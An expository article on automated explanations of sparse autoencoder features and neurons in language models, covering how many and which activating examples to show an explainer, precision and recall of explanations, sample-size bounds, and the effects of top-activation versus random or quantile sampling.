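# Explaining model features from few examples: how many, how representative, and how to check

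## What does a feature explanation claim?

A feature explanation is a short description, usually a phrase or a sentence, of the inputs that activate one part of a neural network. Examples are "days of the week" and "colour-related words". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained models, write these descriptions because a model's internals are otherwise just unlabelled numbers. They collect some inputs that activate the part and describe what those inputs have in common. They then rely on the description for inputs that nobody has looked at. An explanation is therefore a generalisation from a sample, and it can be wrong even when it fits every example in the sample.

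### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a unit inside the model that takes one value on each input. It may be a single neuron (one entry in that list), a direction (a weighted sum of entries), or a unit of a second network that researchers attach to the model to break the activations into parts. A feature is active, or fires, when its value is above zero. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a set of tools for studying the company's Gemma models, describes a feature as a detector that lights up for a specific concept, such as cats in the sentence "I like cats". This picture is useful, but the concept is the researchers' guess, because the network produces only the value.

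Single neurons make poor detectors, because most of them fire in several kinds of context that have little to do with one another. One proposed reason is superposition: a layer can hold more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own direction and the directions overlap a little. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved how far this can go. Suppose a layer has to store m concepts, of which at most k are present in any one text. Then a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and to read each one off, with a small error, by a weighted sum. The proof picks directions so close to perpendicular that a reading of one concept picks up less than ε/k from any other; with k concepts present, the total error stays below ε. Since m enters only through its logarithm, the number of concepts can grow exponentially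 with the number of neurons. (This is a result about what a layer could hold if it stores concepts linearly. It is no count of what any particular model does hold.)

Researchers usually separate the overlapping directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that is trained to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list, f = σ(Wx + b), and a decoder computes an approximation of x from that list, x̂ = Vf + c. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping nearly every entry of f at zero. Some designs do this by penalizing active entries; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead kept the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Each entry of f is one feature, which many papers call a latent. The features have no names at first because training doesn't specify which concepts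 they should represent.

An SAE can also have a great many features, because the researchers who train it choose the length of f. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs with between 16,000 and 1 million features each, covering every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Nobody can read examples for that many features, so language models now write most explanations.

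### The explanation pipeline

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the automated method. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL and published explanations for all 307,200 of them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version for SAE features, and their settings give a fair idea of the procedure.

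The researchers first ran the model over a corpus of 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature fired. Some features drop out at this stage because they fire too rarely. In an SAE with 131,000 features on the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. For each remaining feature, the researchers selected 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each, marked the activating tokens, and wrote the activation strength after each one. They then prompted an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe concisely what the excerpts have in common. For one feature, whose excerpts included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the explainer described words of directional movement or change that often indicate a return or reversal. Finally, a scorer model received the explanation and further excerpts, and predicted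 which of them activate the feature. Explaining a million features this way would cost about $200.

More recent work follows the same outline but changes the details. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws the excerpts for explaining and testing from separate sets of articles, about 500,000 tokens each, so that a description can't score well just by fitting the texts it was based on. The explainer receives up to ten of the top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, because the strongest examples alone can mislead. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's. The test uses up to 50 activating and 50 random inactive excerpts per feature, and a harder version takes the inactive excerpts from places where a similar feature fires.

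Three scores are in common use, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, define them compactly:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts from the explanation how strongly the feature fires at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
- Detection: the scorer judges whether the feature fires anywhere in a whole excerpt. The score measures how well these judgements separate activating from non-activating excerpts, and 0.5 is chance.
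- Fuzzing: each excerpt comes with certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature really fires. Chance is again 0.5.

Detection is the more forgiving of the two newer tests, since the scorer need not locate the token. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explanation which names the right token and misses the context can do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection, which is a reason to run both. (A feature's score also shifts with the random draw of examples, so a single figure deserves some caution.)

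### Recall and precision

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. They class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and ask for successful predictions on unseen positive and negative examples before they call the evidence even moderate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already written the hypothesis out in full: the feature activates on *all and only* the inputs that fit the explanation. "All" and "only" are separate claims, and each can fail without the other. Write a(x) for the feature's value on an input x, and E for the explanation. Then:

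recall = P(x fits E | a(x) > 0)

precision = P(a(x) > 0 | x fits E)

Recall is the share of activating inputs that the explanation picks out. If it is low, the feature also fires on inputs the explanation leaves out. Precision is the share of inputs picked out by the explanation that activate the feature. If it is low, the explanation includes inputs that don't activate the feature. Both measures concern inputs beyond the examples. Forty activating excerpts are some evidence about recall, because they are a sample of the inputs where a(x) > 0. They are no evidence about precision, because estimating it requires inputs that fit the description but might *not* activate the feature, and choosing only activating excerpts excludes all such inputs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe this as the difference between what a feature does and what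 it fails to do.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give a toy example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. The explanation "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, because it misses the cat. "Animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. Only "pet" scores 1 on both, and recall alone cannot distinguish it from "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues note that perhaps the most common way of checking explanations, in which people look at strongly activating inputs and judge whether the description fits, measures only recall.

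With real explanations the gap can be large. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of those GPT-4 had explained. To measure precision, they had another language model list words and phrases that fit each explanation, placed these in sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether that text fit the explanation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron labeled "days of the week" fired for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across the 300 neurons, a combined measure of precision and recall had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so within this group a higher score did not indicate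 a better explanation. SAE features generally get better explanations than neurons do, but the weakness Huang and colleagues found is in the scoring method, which is also used for SAE features.

"Precision" and "recall" swap meanings between papers, depending on whether the explanation or the feature is treated as the predictor. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues use the explanation to predict the feature's activity, which gives the definitions above. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) instead uses the feature's activity to predict whether the concept is present. Its "recall" is therefore the probability that the neuron is active given that the concept is present, which is precision in the formulas above. The same three people used the names the other way round in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.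 The meaning of "sensitivity" also varies. Paulo and colleagues apply it to explanations, roughly in the sense of recall, whereas Tian and colleagues apply it to features, to mean the probability that a feature fires on texts resembling its activating examples, which is closer to precision. It is best to ignore the name and check which event the probability is conditioned on.

Both quantities concern only which inputs activate a feature. They ignore how strongly it fires, which Paulo and colleagues defend by arguing that an SAE feature is zero on almost every input, so predicting its activation is mostly a matter of predicting whether it fires. They also ignore how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words connected with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above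 chance. A poor score can therefore mean that someone looked for a pattern in the feature's inputs when the pattern was in its effect on the output.

### The "don't stop" feature

The standard example of a wrong explanation that scores well comes from the original OpenAI project, in which Leo Gao found a neuron that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues later recounted that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still gets a high score, because the simulation score depends mostly on recall. This explanation has perfect recall, since the word is present wherever the neuron fires, but poor precision, since it also covers "the bus stop" and "stop the car", where the neuron does not fire.

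Huang and colleagues explain why the score misses this. The original test used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The five top-activating texts contain "stop" and the neuron fires on them, as predicted. The random five could expose the error only if one of them contained "stop" without "don't" or "can't" in front of it. Suppose one text in 500 does. The chance that at least one of the five does is then 1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵, or about 1%. In the other 99% of tests, the explanation correctly predicts that the neuron won't fire on the random texts, and the score comes out high. The rarer the word, the less likely the test is to catch the error. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in larger SAEs, because their features are sparser and more specific, which makes it easier for a description to be too broad.

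An explanation can also be too narrow. In a 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI retells the example with "won't" in place of "can't" and considers the explanation "stop, but only after don't". Every input that fits it activates the feature, so precision is high, but it misses all the firings after "won't". Gao and colleagues measured a real case when they tried a type of explanation that takes less compute, a pattern of tokens with wildcards. For one feature, the pattern was almost always right where it applied (a precision of 0.97) but missed nearly half of the feature's activity (a recall of 0.56).

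### Support and representativeness

Two properties of the sample, support and representativeness, determine whether the examples could have led an explainer to the right description. Support is the number of independent inputs in which the feature fires. Ten web pages that quote the same song lyric contain "don't stop" ten times but give about as much support as one page, because they aren't independent. Representativeness is how closely the examples match the whole set of inputs the explanation makes a claim about. If the explanation claims that the feature fires on all and only the inputs that fit a description, that set includes any inputs that fit the description but don't make the feature fire.

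Plenty of support does not make up for poor representativeness. Suppose an explainer sees 400 unrelated texts that all activate the "don't stop" feature. A careful explainer might notice that "don't" or "can't" comes before every "stop", but nothing in the texts contradicts the plain explanation "stop", and 4,000 more texts of the same kind would not contradict it either. A single text with "bus stop" and the feature at zero would contradict it. Unrepresentative examples can also hide a recall problem. If all 400 texts came from a collection that contains "don't stop" but never "can't stop", the narrow explanation "don't stop" would fit every one of them, even though the feature also activates on "can't stop".

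A fairly drawn sample can also be too small. Suppose seven in ten of the feature's firings follow "don't" and three in ten follow "can't", and someone draws three activating texts at random. The chance that all three contain "don't stop" is 0.7³, or 0.34, so about one such sample in three would contain no examples of "can't".

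## How many examples are enough?

With three random examples of the "don't stop" feature, there is a one-in-three chance that none contains "can't stop". With ten, the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten examples would usually be enough to write the right description of this feature. Testing the description takes a larger sample, because the examples then have to support an estimate of how often it holds, rather than just suggest it.

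### Examples shown to the explainer

Paulo and colleagues varied the number of excerpts in the explainer's prompt. They used more than 500 features from Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, and scored each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts.

| Excerpts shown | Median detection score | Middle half of the features | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.73 |
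| 20 | 0.72 | 0.60–0.84 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.62–0.84 | 0.75 |

Random explanations scored 0.51 on detection. Showing the explainer ten excerpts raised the score by 0.20, and showing it thirty more added only 0.03. Using the 70-billion-parameter explainer instead of one with 8 billion raised the score by 0.04. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of more examples seems to level off, at least with this explainer.

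The detection score is a poor way to tell whether ten examples are enough, because it drops very little when an explanation omits a less common context. Suppose a tenth of a feature's firings come from a second context, and an explainer that never sees this context leaves it out. The chance that random examples all miss the context is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, with ten examples and 1.5% with forty. Leaving it out lowers an explanation's recall by at most 0.1 and, since half the test excerpts are non-activating, its detection score by at most 0.05. Over many such features, about a third of the explanations written from ten examples would omit the second context, but the average score would fall by at most 0.05 × 0.35, or 0.017. With forty examples, it would fall by less than 0.001.

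Gains in precision would barely show up either, because random non-activating excerpts rarely reveal that a description, such as plain "stop", is too broad. Van der Ben and colleagues, who reviewed this literature, also question the small gain that did appear, because explainers given more examples may write more general descriptions rather than more accurate ones.

The comparison also doesn't show how many examples are enough for rare features. Each explanation was tested on 100 activating excerpts, and a feature that fires only a few dozen times doesn't have that many. The explainer may have caused the plateau, because it had to compress all its examples into one short description. A stronger model might gain more from sixty excerpts.

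Work from 2026 has relied on this ablation more than extended it. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction, and compared these texts with corpus excerpts as input to an explainer. They showed the explainer 16 examples per SAE feature, noting that Paulo and colleagues' scores were flat from 10 to 60 examples. They did not test any other number.

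Researchers varied the number of examples in a different task, identifying the concept behind a steering vector. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A judge model saw one, two, four or eight texts for each vector and picked the concept from ten candidates. For 334 concepts found in ordinary text, the judge was right 43% of the time with one top corpus excerpt and 61% with eight. With texts labelled as containing the concept, it was right 96% of the time with one and 99% with eight. For 128 concepts found in code, accuracy with labelled texts rose from 51% with one to 83% with eight. Picking from a list is easier than writing a description, so these figures don't transfer directly to SAE explanations. They do show that no single number of examples can be right for every feature, since the number needed depends on how much each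 example reveals about the concept.

The explainer can also have less material than the number of examples suggests. In the SAE experiment, descriptions based on 16 corpus excerpts picked out 71% of new activating excerpts, while descriptions based on 16 generated texts picked out 38%. The generated texts were more alike. By a measure that counts distinct texts, eight generated texts were equivalent to 2.2 distinct texts, and eight corpus excerpts to 2.9. Lack of variety may not fully explain the difference, because the generated texts were also shorter, and choosing the most varied 16 out of 64 raised the detection score only from 0.68 to 0.69.

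### Examples used to test the explanation

Suppose a tester draws ten activating inputs at random and all ten fit the explanation. If the true recall is p, this happens with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.74 that probability is 0.05, and at any lower recall it is smaller still. So 0.74 is the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall: a worse explanation would pass the test less than one time in twenty. For n fits out of n, the bound is

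p_low = 0.05^(1/n).

| Inputs that fit | Lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 40 of 40 | 0.93 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.97 |
| 299 of 299 | 0.99 |

For large n the bound is close to 1 − 3/n. A single miss lowers it substantially. Nine fits out of ten give a bound of only 0.61, and supporting a recall of 0.95 takes 93 inputs with one miss, compared with 59 with none. The same equation applies to the examples shown to an explainer. A context that accounts for 5% of a feature's firings has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 59 random examples.

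People tend to expect too much of small samples. In "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers" (1971), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment that had given a significant result with 20 subjects, and asked researchers at professional meetings how likely a repeat with 10 subjects was to be significant on its own. The median answer was 85%, but the correct figure is a little under 50%. People can easily become overconfident in the same way about a feature's description when they see ten excerpts that all fit it.

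The formula assumes random draws from the inputs that the claim is about. For recall these are the activating inputs, and for precision they are the inputs that fit the explanation. The formula fails when the examples aren't independent or when someone has picked them for their high activation. If a feature fires on 5,000 inputs and the ten strongest all fit the explanation, the tester knows only that recall is at least 10/5,000, or 0.002.

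The amount of testing varies widely across recent papers. The last column of the table below gives the lower bound on recall if the activating excerpts in the test are a random sample and all of them fit the explanation.

| Work | Excerpts shown | Activating excerpts in the test | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 | 100 | 0.97 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 30 | up to 50 | 0.94 |
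| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | 16 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | up to 10 | 10 | none |

Van der Ben and colleagues can't derive a bound from their ten excerpts because those excerpts are the strongest ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' figure is optimistic because they drew equal numbers of examples from four bands of activation strength, which overrepresents strong firings.

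Passing a significance test is much easier than meeting any of these bounds. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies features of a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biomolecules. In each trial, a judge receives four pieces of input that activate a feature and one intruder, and has to identify the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Each feature had 24 to 54 trials, with a median of 42. Of 141 features, 61 passed a binomial test against chance. With 42 trials, 14 correct picks are enough for p < 0.05, so a feature can pass even if the judge is wrong two times in three. The paper's results use a stricter criterion, an accuracy of at least 0.5.

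### Choosing among many candidate explanations

The binomial bound also assumes that the explanation was chosen before the examples were seen, but an explainer chooses a description because it fits the examples. If 1,000 candidate concepts each apply to a random half of all inputs and have nothing to do with the feature, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten random examples. On average, about one of them will fit all ten by luck, and the explainer could choose it as a spurious explanation.

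Yan and colleagues calculated how much data prevents this. They consider methods, mostly for image models, that score every concept in a fixed list C against a feature and keep the best. Take a score that is a share, such as the share of inputs on which the concept and the feature agree (both present or both absent). Write s for its true value and ŝ for its value on n random inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, gives for any one concept

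P(|ŝ − s| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−2nr²).

The chance that at least one concept in the list is off by r or more is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, which is 2|C| exp(−2nr²). This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ, the risk of error one is willing to run, and solving for r gives

r = √( log(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score in the list is then within r of its true value. The highest-scoring concept can still be worse than the best one in the list, but by at most 2r, because its score may be up to r too high and the best concept's score up to r too low.

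With 1,000 concepts, δ = 0.05 and r = 0.05, n is about 2,120. Halving r quadruples n. The number of concepts matters much less because n depends on the logarithm of |C|. At the same δ and r, 20,000 concepts require about 2,720 inputs, and a single concept requires 738.

The figure for a single concept is a good argument for testing on fresh inputs. A language model that writes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is choosing among 50,000²⁰ possible explanations, for which the formula gives about 44,000 inputs. If the explainer finishes before the tester draws any inputs, only one candidate remains and 738 are enough. (Even this is generous. Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible true share, which makes it wasteful when the share is near 1. A one-sided version needs 600 inputs to support a bound of 0.95 when every input fits, whereas the exact calculation needs 59.)

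For precision, n counts only the inputs that fit the explanation, and for recall, only the inputs that activate the feature. This effective sample size is smaller than the probing dataset. (Yan and colleagues' summary table defines the relevant terms as fractions of the dataset, but the derivation in their appendix correctly uses counts. With fractions, the error would not shrink as the dataset grew.) Suppose a concept occurs in one input in 1,000. With the same list and δ, a researcher needs 2,120 inputs that contain the concept to estimate within 0.05 how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Finding that many takes about 2.1 million random inputs.

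Yan and colleagues checked the theory with simulated data. Their simulated feature fires on 5% of inputs, and they paired it with a common concept and a rare one. The true values follow from the probabilities they chose:

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with the concept | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy (concept and feature agree) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.018 |
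| Precision | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The paper drew 1,000 datasets at each size and recorded the error that 95% of them stayed below. For the common concept, the errors in recall and precision shrank at about the same speed as the datasets grew. For the rare concept, the error in what the paper calls precision shrank much more slowly. The paper swaps the two names, so this is the measure usually called recall. It shrank more slowly because among 10,000 inputs about 500 activate the feature, but only about ten contain the rare concept. The error in AUROC, the probability that an input with the concept activates the feature more strongly than an input without it, also shrank slowly for the rare concept.

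Accuracy converged fastest in both cases, and Yan and colleagues suggest changing the measure when a concept is rare. That advice needs some care, because even a precise estimate of accuracy is little help in judging whether an explanation is good. Accuracy is nearly the same for the two concepts, 0.96 and 0.95, although the rare one accounts for less than 2% of the feature's firings. It converges quickly because every input counts towards n, but it is uninformative because most of those inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the feature.

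They also ran a small demonstration with real images, using an automatic method that matches neurons to words. As the probing dataset grew from 100 to 50,000 images, one neuron's label switched between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles".

### Features that rarely fire

Most SAE features are at least as rare as the rare concept in that simulation. Paulo and colleagues report that most of theirs fire on less than 0.1% of the dataset. In their 131,000-feature SAE, 30% of features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, or at most once per 50,000 tokens on average. At that rate, a tester needs about 3 million tokens to collect 59 activating examples and about 106 million to collect 2,120. Support grows even more slowly, because a feature often fires several times in one document.

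A feature that never fired isn't necessarily dead. By the same bound as before, zero firings in 10 million independent trials are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10 million, and the real limit is looser because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The counts also depend on the text and the passage length. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of features never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, that share fell to 5%. With the Pile, a text collection closer to the training data, 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the original text.

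Smaller probing datasets run out of examples sooner. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from the Pile and planned to show the explainer ten examples per feature. Only 143 of the 258 features that fired in Pythia-160M had ten examples, as did 130 of 244 in the larger Apertus-8B. The explainer worked from fewer than ten examples for the rest. De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched 16 million tokens for test material, and their second test set contained no activating excerpt for 29 of their 128 rarest features.

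Researchers often leave out rare features because they have too few examples, so their averages describe only the features that remain. Tian and colleagues kept only features with at least 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, and required that 90% of those texts still activate the feature after shortening. Together, the two filters removed 35% of the features in their smaller SAEs (up to 65,000 features). In the Gemma Scope SAEs, they removed 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of 1 million. The results for the widest SAE therefore describe about a fifth of its features, and Tian and colleagues warn that the selection may favour simpler ones.

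Rarity by itself does not make a feature hard to explain. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports no correlation between how often a feature fires and how well its explanation predicts it. One of the best-explained features, labelled as elevation of the hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle under the lungs), was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples. Its explanation had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.97. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of activating examples, not their share of the data. If they were independent, 159 examples would be plenty for a bound of 0.95, although finding them took half a million samples.

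### Telling two explanations apart

Comparing two explanations of the same feature takes more data than testing one. With 200 test excerpts and a detection score of 0.74, the standard error for a single feature is about 0.03, as large as the gain from ten to forty examples in Paulo and colleagues' ablation. They could detect that gain because they looked at hundreds of features. For one feature, distinguishing a score of 0.74 from 0.71 would take about 3,500 excerpts per explanation, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

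That chance of success is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for 0.8. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied power analysis to probing in *On the data requirements of probing*. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a model's activations to find out whether they encode a property such as verb tense. To compare two classifiers on the same test items, they used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Testing two explanations on the same excerpts would save data in the same way.

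The number of test items needed depended heavily on the size of the difference. For the tense task, 1,024 items were too few to separate activations of the language model BERT from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, but 4,096 were enough. Zhu and colleagues also compared GloVe vectors with noisy copies of the same vectors. 1,024 items were enough when the noise had variance 0.1, but up to 16,384 were needed when the variance was 0.03. In another comparison, between a simple and a slightly more complex classifier detecting swapped words, even 16,384 items showed no reliable difference. Zhu and colleagues call such a comparison collapsed, meaning that there may be no difference to find, however much data is collected.

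Zhu and colleagues propose running a small pilot study, measuring the difference between the two scores, and putting half of that difference into a generalisation bound like the one above to calculate the size of the full dataset. The recommended sizes err on the side of too much data and vary widely with the pilot. For BERT against GloVe, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, although about 16,000 (together with the 4,096 test items) had already been enough. The bound divides by the square of the measured difference, so a pilot that happens to find a small difference greatly inflates the recommendation. Judging by their noise experiments, it would probably need fewer examples to enlarge the test set in steps, estimate the power at each step by resampling the results, and stop when it reaches 0.8.

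## What is lost when the examples are only the strongest activations?

Most of these sample-size calculations assume random draws, but many researchers instead rank inputs by how strongly the feature fires and read the ones at the top. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an older version of this procedure, in which GPT-4 writes the explanation from five of the 20 strongest fragments out of 50,000. The test uses five top and five random fragments, as in OpenAI's original project. The practice is still common, and in July 2026 van der Ben and colleagues called the ten highest-activating sequences the standard choice.

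It makes sense to use the strongest activations as examples because the feature's pattern is often easiest to see in them, and because a program can keep a running list of the strongest inputs without storing the rest. A strong activation also adds more to the SAE's output than a weak one, because the decoder multiplies the feature's value by a fixed direction.

The strongest activations are an extreme sample, so a small difference in strength between two contexts can exclude one of them. Suppose the "don't stop" feature fires on 3,500 texts with "don't stop" and 1,500 with "can't stop". In both groups the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 10 for "don't stop" and 9 for "can't stop". Ten random texts would include three with "can't stop" on average. The ten strongest would include about 0.12, so about seven in eight such lists would have none.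 Even the forty strongest texts would include fewer than one with "can't stop" on average, compared with twelve in a random forty.

### Three ways to choose examples

Take a feature with 5,000 activating excerpts and an explainer that will see forty of them.

- Top sampling: sort the excerpts by their highest activation and take the first forty. All of them come from the strongest 0.8%.
- Random sampling: draw forty of the 5,000, each with the same chance.
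- Quantile sampling: sort the excerpts, cut the list into groups of equal size, and draw the same number from each. With ten groups (deciles) of 500 excerpts, that means four draws per group.

Random and quantile sampling produce similar sets of examples. Each decile holds a tenth of the excerpts, so a random sample of forty contains four from each decile on average, while quantile sampling takes exactly four from each. Both usually miss the strongest 1% of excerpts. The chance that none of the forty comes from that group is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, with random sampling and 0.9⁴, or 66%, with quantile sampling.

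Mixing top examples with weaker ones avoids this gap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the ten top examples plus five from each quartile. For this feature, a third of the examples would come from the strongest 0.2% of activations, and the rest would be spread over the whole range.

### What the choice does to explanations

Paulo and colleagues compared the three schemes using the same test as for the number of examples. They tested each explanation on 200 excerpts, of which 100 were activating, ten from each decile. The table gives median scores.

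| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

For the embedding score, a small language model turns the explanation and each excerpt into vectors, and the score measures how well their similarity separates activating from non-activating excerpts (0.5 is chance). Only this score favours top examples. That result deserves less weight because embedding scores correlated at only 0.32 with human ratings of the explanations, against 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Embedding similarity also seems to suit explanations that name a topic. For a feature that fires on words like "plus", an explanation about logical operators and conjunctions had a good simulation score (0.73) but a below-chance embedding score (0.43).

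The schemes also differed in the kind of error they led to, which the medians don't show. With explanations from top examples, the scorer was better at rejecting non-activating excerpts but had lower recall, missing more of the activating excerpts, especially in the weakest deciles. Accuracy also fell towards the weak end with the other two schemes, though less steeply. The improvement in rejecting non-activating excerpts is harder to judge, because those excerpts were random and therefore fairly easy to reject.

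This loss is visible only because the test covered all ten deciles. If researchers explain a feature from its top excerpts and test the explanation on other top excerpts, as in the older procedure, a description that fits only strong activations can get an excellent score.

The choice of examples can matter far more for an individual feature than it does for the median. The explainer was given only the top examples of one feature and wrote that it represents the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, as in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second explanation raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93 and suggests that the feature responds to the spelling as much as to the concept.

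For a second feature, the top examples instead produced the higher-scoring explanation. It described food, often leftovers, and eating, serving or storing it, and scored 0.89 on detection. Random examples led to an explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues report that sampling from deciles can also produce explanations too broad to mean anything.

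Most of the food feature's weaker activations also fit the food pattern. Using the food explanation, the scorer reached an accuracy of 0.89 on 200 excerpts, or 178 correct answers. Even if it classified all 100 non-activating excerpts correctly, it must have classified at least 78 of the 100 activating ones correctly, and those 100 were drawn equally from all ten deciles. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, did not identify the pattern, but a stronger explainer might have found it in the same random sample.

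Either scheme can fail badly on a given feature, so one sensible response is to write an explanation from each kind of sample and keep the one that does better on fresh excerpts. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, writing a second set of explanations for a million features costs another $200, while scoring one set by detection costs about $5,900.

### Are weak activations noise?

All of this gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones. Someone who prefers top examples could object that weak activations are mostly noise. If so, an explanation loses nothing by ignoring them, and showing them to the explainer will only make its explanation worse.

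The best recent support for this view is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input through a few active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the original neurons but set all except the most active (about 50) to zero on each token. After they trained a linear correction on the result, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when transcoders replaced the layers. The discarded activations evidently mattered little to the model's predictions.

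But keeping the strongest neurons on each token is very different from keeping the strongest examples of each neuron. A layer of Gemma 3 4B, one of the models they tested, has 10,240 neurons. If 50 are kept on each token, the average neuron still fires on about 0.5% of tokens, or about 49,000 times in 10 million tokens. The result is a reason to drop the weakest activations, but not to describe a neuron from its ten strongest excerpts, which would be about 0.02% of what remains.

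Another experiment in the same paper shows that the top ten excerpts can make neurons look much cleaner than they are. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten excerpts for each of two features and decided which feature a new excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts were the top ten, the judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski drew one excerpt from each decile instead, the judge did noticeably worse with neurons. The neurons' broader activations form several clusters with different meanings.

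In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on a vision model comes from its strongest inputs. They set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. Then they ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the highest activation.

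| Strongest images included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 100 has about 7.6 times the effect of an average image, so strong activations are individually more important, but there are very few of them. Popular methods of the time described a neuron from only its top 15 or top 100 images, which left out more than 98% of its effect.

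This is limited evidence about SAE features for two reasons. First, they are zero on almost every input, so they have no long tail of weak activity across the whole dataset. Second, the measure adds up absolute changes, so it would also count random disturbance as an effect. A weak activation can affect the output without following any pattern that a description could capture.

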